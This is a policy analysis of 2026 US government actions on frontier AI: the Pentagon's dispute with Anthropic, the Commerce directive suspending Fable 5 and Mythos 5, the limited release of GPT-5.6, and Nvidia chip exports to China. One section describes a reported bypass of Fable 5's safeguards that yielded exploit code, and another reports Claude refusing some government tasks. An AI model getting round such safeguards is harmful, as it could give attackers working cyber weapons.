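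The accord also departed from the June executive order, which has government agencies examine the most capable models. Under the accord, a company engages outsiders to examine its controls and report to its board. The accord doesn't repeal the order, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step towards lighter regulation.

Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to a later version of the AP story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It will coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, but neither task involves inspecting companies.

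Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on December 3 and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The meeting came more than nine weeks after the signing, and the companies still had until the end of the year to hire the auditors on whom the accord depends. Officials are following up, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies make their announcements on time, but the accord provides for no consequence if a company does not.

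The one visible act of restraint by a developer that week was OpenAI's decision to hold back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI announced the decision on September 28, the day before it signed the accord.

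## How the federal government acted against Anthropic in 2026

The June order and the September accord depended on developers' consent, but the Trump administration twice acted against Anthropic without its consent. In late February and March it cut the company off from federal work, and in June it forced the company's two newest models off the market. It relied on procurement and export statutes that Congress had passed years earlier for other purposes.

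### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

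Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that existing law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind, and that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor with such control creates uncertainty for the military.

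That worry is reasonable, because commanders need to know that their software will work. But the two restrictions were contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by labeling it a "supply chain risk". Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

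Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label. He added that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered work unrelated to defence.

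The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, obeyed that same Friday by suspending the models, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days.

Sources date the supply chain risk label differently because the announcement came before the formal determination. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates it to February, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) dates it to March. According to the court record, Hegseth announced the label on February 27 and signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4, and on March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

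### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
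| First ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | Refused to suspend the label, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2, after both social media posts. The memo warned that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude, a claim the government later dropped. It also said the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

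The Pentagon's conduct did not suggest much fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted a different statute, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

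The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users. In the example the government raised repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

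The two courts also disagreed about motive, and the evidence gives each some support. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract clause on February 24, so he would presumably not have applied the label if Anthropic had signed, however much Amodei had criticised the government. That favours the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why Hegseth told contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment.

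The case was still open in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

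Contractors must still follow the restrictions on Claude in their defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The California court's permanent injunction applies to the government's broader measures.

The industry mostly took Anthropic's side in court. The trade groups TechNet and CCIA joined a brief supporting the company, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI itself announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

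The procurement ban gave the government control over who supplied its AI, but neither the ban nor the label made Anthropic change its terms. The company kept both restrictions, even though it told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### How the June 12 directive worked

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

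At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments, but its export rules also let it use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. According to Just Security's legal analysis, Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

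The letter covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It could apply inside the country because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore need a licence, just like a customer in Paris. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule.

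Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, although the order allowed American users to keep their access. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

### Why lawyers dispute the legal basis

Export law plainly covers technology that someone sends abroad. It is much less clear that it covers a customer who types a question into a model running on an American server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

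- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model. They are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees, not ordinary customers.
- **Dangerous answers**, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so it might cover some of these answers.
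- **Any use of the model.** Commerce has not traditionally treated foreign access to American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not go that far.

Rozenshtein still found the legal basis "facially plausible", unlike that of the supply chain label. He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the earlier dispute, so he had no obvious bias towards the government.

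Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical and draws on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter named the two models rather than particular answers, which makes the second theory hard to use. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to citizens of every foreign country. A "release" of technology normally means revealing something like source code, which a user of Fable 5 never sees.

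The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If distillation works well enough, access to a model may be nearly as good as a copy of it. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation. But software companies can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, and the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

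A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The directive followed a report from Amazon. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. It had little to gain from shutting down models it helps sell, so it probably considered the finding serious. It may also not have expected the government to respond as it did.

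David Sacks, giving the government's side, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier developer could release anything.

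Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. This may be what Sacks meant by a weapon. But Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an incentive to play the problem down, but its account is more specific than Sacks's, and anyone with the report could check it by giving the same task to the other models. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Neither of Anthropic's statements responds to Sacks's allegation of a refusal or mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model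 before the letter arrived.

The directive seems more likely to have come from real alarm about hacking, made worse by distrust of Anthropic, than from revenge alone. Many observers suspected a grudge, because Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treated the directive as a continuation of the feud over military uses. But the administration was also using Anthropic's models for its own cyber defence, and two weeks after the directive it restricted OpenAI too.

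Some blamed Anthropic for inviting the intervention. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature", but he also condemned the directive. Anthropic replied that the directive was not the transparent, statutory process it had asked for.

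### What Anthropic gave in return

The government backed down in two stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, 18 days after the controls began, he lifted them for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

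Anthropic's own list is longer. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised designated agencies:

- early access to each model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
- prompt notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

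Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it presented the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The threat behind the list was new, since Lutnick's letter gave Commerce a stated reason to act if the company fell short.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing dangerous, users got a slightly worse product and almost no extra safety. Either way, a frontier developer changed its product because of a government order, which no state law on frontier AI is publicly known to have done.

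### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public.

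OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to the process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). He said publicly that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA). In its announcement, the company argued that the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems (Cybersecurity Dive).

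CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

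### Is this de facto licensing?

The White House can cite the licensing clause in the June executive order. Just Security argues that a president would in any case need a statute to create a mandatory system, and that courts would quickly block one created without it.

Critics of the order judge it by what happened to the models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order set up a mandatory system of approval before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. It treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, so that OpenAI was not really free to refuse a later request.

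The critics are mostly right about June and July. OpenAI wanted a public launch, the government asked for a limited one, and OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its newest products overnight. In practice, it waited for the government's consent although no law required it to. An informal request was also harder to challenge than a formal licence, because there was no rule for a court to strike down. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to avoid a dispute, such as its Pentagon business, but those also depended on the government's goodwill.

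The evidence for a permanent system is weaker. Two cases in one month could have been an improvised response to a sudden jump in hacking ability, and Commerce had not yet finished the testing framework that the June order called for. The framework was later finished, but in November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So outsiders can't tell whether developers now need approval or whether the government treats them equally.

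The secrecy would make favouritism very hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure and court review.

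### Power over releases and power over development

The government took two of the world's leading models away from their users within hours of a letter, without a vote or a hearing. Anthropic's record lobbying did not prevent it. This is strong evidence that American officials can constrain a frontier developer.

But the power was crude. Commerce had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could know in advance how to comply. The letter gave Anthropic no details to contest, and there was no clear way to appeal. Foreign governments that relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems lost access to it as well. A week earlier, the president had said in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut off AI that the American military depends on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that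 a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

The quick reversal has at least two explanations. Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and the government had tested the fix, which might be enough to explain it. But Rozenshtein also thought that officials wanted a fast settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That would be structural power, though Anthropic's concessions show that it still had to bargain.

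The directive gave the government much less control over how Anthropic develops AI. The company could still train a more capable model, and its American staff could keep using Mythos 5 internally. But the directive barred foreign employees from the two models. Because AI laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, a long ban could have slowed Anthropic's work, including its work on fixing the safeguards. Lutnick lifted this ban in the first stage of the settlement. Anthropic's published commitments let officials test a model before its broad release, but do not limit training or require the company to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

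## Nvidia and the limits on selling AI chips to China

Export law fits chips much better than it fits models used over the internet. Chips have to be physically shipped, and the leading designer of chips for training frontier models, Nvidia, is American. The US government has restricted Nvidia's sales to China since 2022. In 2025 the company campaigned to loosen the restrictions and won concessions from President Trump that many in Congress wanted to block.

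### Why chips are a point of control

American laboratories now train models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese manufacturers can't make nearly enough comparable chips to meet demand from Chinese developers. The House Select Committee on China (2025) credits controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory for this shortfall, and puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%.

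The shortage seems to have affected the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. DeepSeek had also repeatedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

To sell a restricted chip abroad, a company applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" means they weigh each one and can attach conditions. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies generally can't supply without a licence.

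### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

Nvidia has often responded to export limits by designing chips that comply with them. After the U.S. government banned sales of two of its stronger chips to China in late 2023, Nvidia made a weaker one, the H20, that the rules allowed. The H20 sold very well there, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

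In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and planned to enforce it from May 15. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nineteen low-risk countries could buy advanced chips mostly without restriction, 25 embargoed ones, including China, could buy almost none, and all others fell into a middle tier. The rule also controlled the export of some models' weights.

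Nvidia said the rule rested on "doomer science fiction". Two days before enforcement was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, a reason that had little to do with Nvidia. The new administration probably also needed little persuading to drop a rule that its predecessor had issued at the last minute.

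Commerce told its officers not to enforce the rule but did not complete the repeal procedure, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce later drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

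### Nvidia's campaign and its opponents

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent more than five times as much in 2025. Nvidia's bigger advantage was its chief executive Jensen Huang's access to Trump. In 2025 the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again in July. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes this as a U-turn that followed Huang's lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China.

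Huang met Trump again on December 3, 2025, and then met a group of Republican senators. He told reporters that export limits had not slowed China's progress in AI and that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). He also argued that the limits mainly helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. On this view, China stays dependent on American technology if it buys Nvidia's chips.

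Nvidia had a great deal to gain from selling chips to China. Before the limits tightened, it held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips and earned 13% of its revenue there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that selling the H200 to China, a much stronger chip than the H20, would "supercharge" its military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Written testimony for the same day, published by the think tank FDD (2026), calls the lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States.

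Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected to Nvidia's habit of comparing the chips it sells to China with its best ones. He thinks they should be compared with the best chip that China can make in large numbers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, so each chip sold to China is one that another customer, often an American one, does not get.

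Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls, to give American developers time to be careful. It is no more neutral than Nvidia, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers and, if Allen is right, for chips.

Huang's claim that the limits have not slowed China is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's troubles. His claim that the limits help China's chipmakers is more plausible, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from someone else. But the Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does, so sales of American chips might have delayed Huawei without making China dependent for long.

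Nvidia's main target in Congress was the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's proposal to make chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia got the measure removed from the annual defence bill in December 2025, with the White House's support. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. He probably overstated the amount, since the company reported spending roughly that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

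### The H200 decision

Later that month Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20 but one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. Trump said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*.

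The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, if the exporter certified that:

- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them;
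- shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

The US government also takes 25% of the value of the chips. It collects the money as a tariff, so the chips travel from Taiwan, where they are assembled, to the United States before going to China.

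Nvidia helped negotiate the detailed licence conditions. According to Semafor's reporting in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials on a January 2026 call that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang. "He wants this to go fast," Teter said. Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, but Nvidia pressed for a threshold in the tens of thousands.

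Commerce sent its proposed conditions to Nvidia, which collected edits from its Chinese customers Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps others, according to a congressional summary of Teter's testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views to the agencies.

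Commerce replied that it has long discussed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security. Consulting an exporter about practical details is normal, but letting the buyers comment on safeguards against themselves is much stranger. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of their edits. Comparing the draft and final conditions would settle that.

### Why the approved chips did not ship

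On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that are normally confidential. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that Commerce had approved 879,868 by May 11, including both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. About 31% were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

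Some of the smaller approvals look careless. New York Times reporters visited the listed addresses of two companies that Commerce had cleared to build the chips into servers and found empty or deserted offices, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*. One of the companies, New Matrix, has owners with ties to a private equity fund on the Entity List.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11, and the records show only permission to sell them. At a later hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless said in her opening statement that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

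The Chinese government was the main obstacle. Chinese buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, a source told Reuters in May. The source said changes on the American side were partly responsible, but did not make clear what had changed. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase, so a sale needs permission from both governments.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Together, these are about 2% of the chips Commerce had approved by May. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allotted chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Running those would take about 625 megawatts, more than the capacity of all the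 city's data centres combined.

Beijing limits purchases to protect its own chipmakers, so it evidently sees dependence on Nvidia as a danger, which weakens Huang's argument. Even so, Chinese developers still train models on Nvidia's chips, though they increasingly run finished models on domestic ones. This may be why Beijing let a few Nvidia chips in. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

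### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

Chinese companies have also gained access to Nvidia chips through other countries. Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could generally rent restricted chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia without breaking US law. Moving the same chips to China without a licence was illegal. Since 2024 US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling. Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

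Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter testified that it decided to stop in October. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Nvidia might not have sold them directly. Teter said he may not have told customers in Southeast Asia about the block, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

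In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the servers were too heavy to smuggle. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers to China. One defendant had texted a request for a forklift, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times. The investigation also found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance.

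Nvidia had unusual access to the officials investigating its customer Megaspeed. In 2025 Kessler let Teter contact the Commerce agents on the case, who replied that discussing a continuing investigation would be "highly unusual". The Justice Department later took over the case. Four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of cases involving Nvidia chips had stalled because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler interfered. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegation "completely false".

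Some of the delay seems to have come from Lutnick rather than Trump. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* reports that, according to Axios' sources, Trump approved action against suspected smuggling at least three times in 2026, but Lutnick delayed it and warned of a trade war with China. These sources were Lutnick's rivals or colleagues in a dispute over who was to blame, so their account calls for some caution.

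### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on October 29, 2026, that American intelligence agencies had found that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset and was close to Jensen Huang. In their account, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned four days later, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. They write that the board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him by November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

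Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's customers sell to other customers, and denied that the company had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

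He also denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang and said he had not suspected her of spying. China rejects the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

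Some of his account is disputed. Teter told House members that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job in China, which he had not mentioned to them the day before, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But no one has proven that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, that Huang gave away secrets, or that Commerce officials blocked investigations to help Nvidia.

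No one has proved that Nvidia paid for the H200 decision. The company donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before it, and Trump owns millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

### New limits and the defence bill

Commerce acted quickly once the scandal broke, issuing a rule on November 16 that restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and putting Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. The rule visibly changed the conduct of one frontier developer, though a Chinese rather than an American one. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

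Congress is close to writing more limits into law through the defence bill:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limits remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

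According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include the three bills on December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing. By December 4 neither chamber had passed the final package. Eastland reports that the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent.

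The bills would hurt Nvidia less than the headlines suggest. The H200 is weaker than Blackwell, so licensed sales of it could probably continue, and Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China. The main change is that no president could reverse that policy alone. Industry lobbying also still influences the details of legislation. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest version would let them do so with American permission.

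Nvidia has changed its position on tracking chips. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating chips would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. Former staffers told Semafor that the company got several bills weakened by relying on most aides' lack of technical knowledge. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to run its own location-tracking software. The technology may have improved since 2025, but the company adopted it only when Congress was about to require something similar.

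### What explains the policy

Revenue is the weakest explanation for the decision to allow the sales. The administration allowed H20 sales in July 2025, a month before Trump announced the government's 15% share. If Nvidia had won the whole $50 billion market that Huang described, a 25% share would have brought in $12.5 billion a year, but actual H200 sales were tiny. The payments probably made the decision easier to defend.

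Trade bargaining explains more about enforcement. Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war, which is a plausible reason for not acting against Megaspeed, and Trump took Huang to his summit with Xi Jinping in May 2026. But Beijing told its companies not to rush to accept the H200, so the chip was a weak concession, if it was meant as one.

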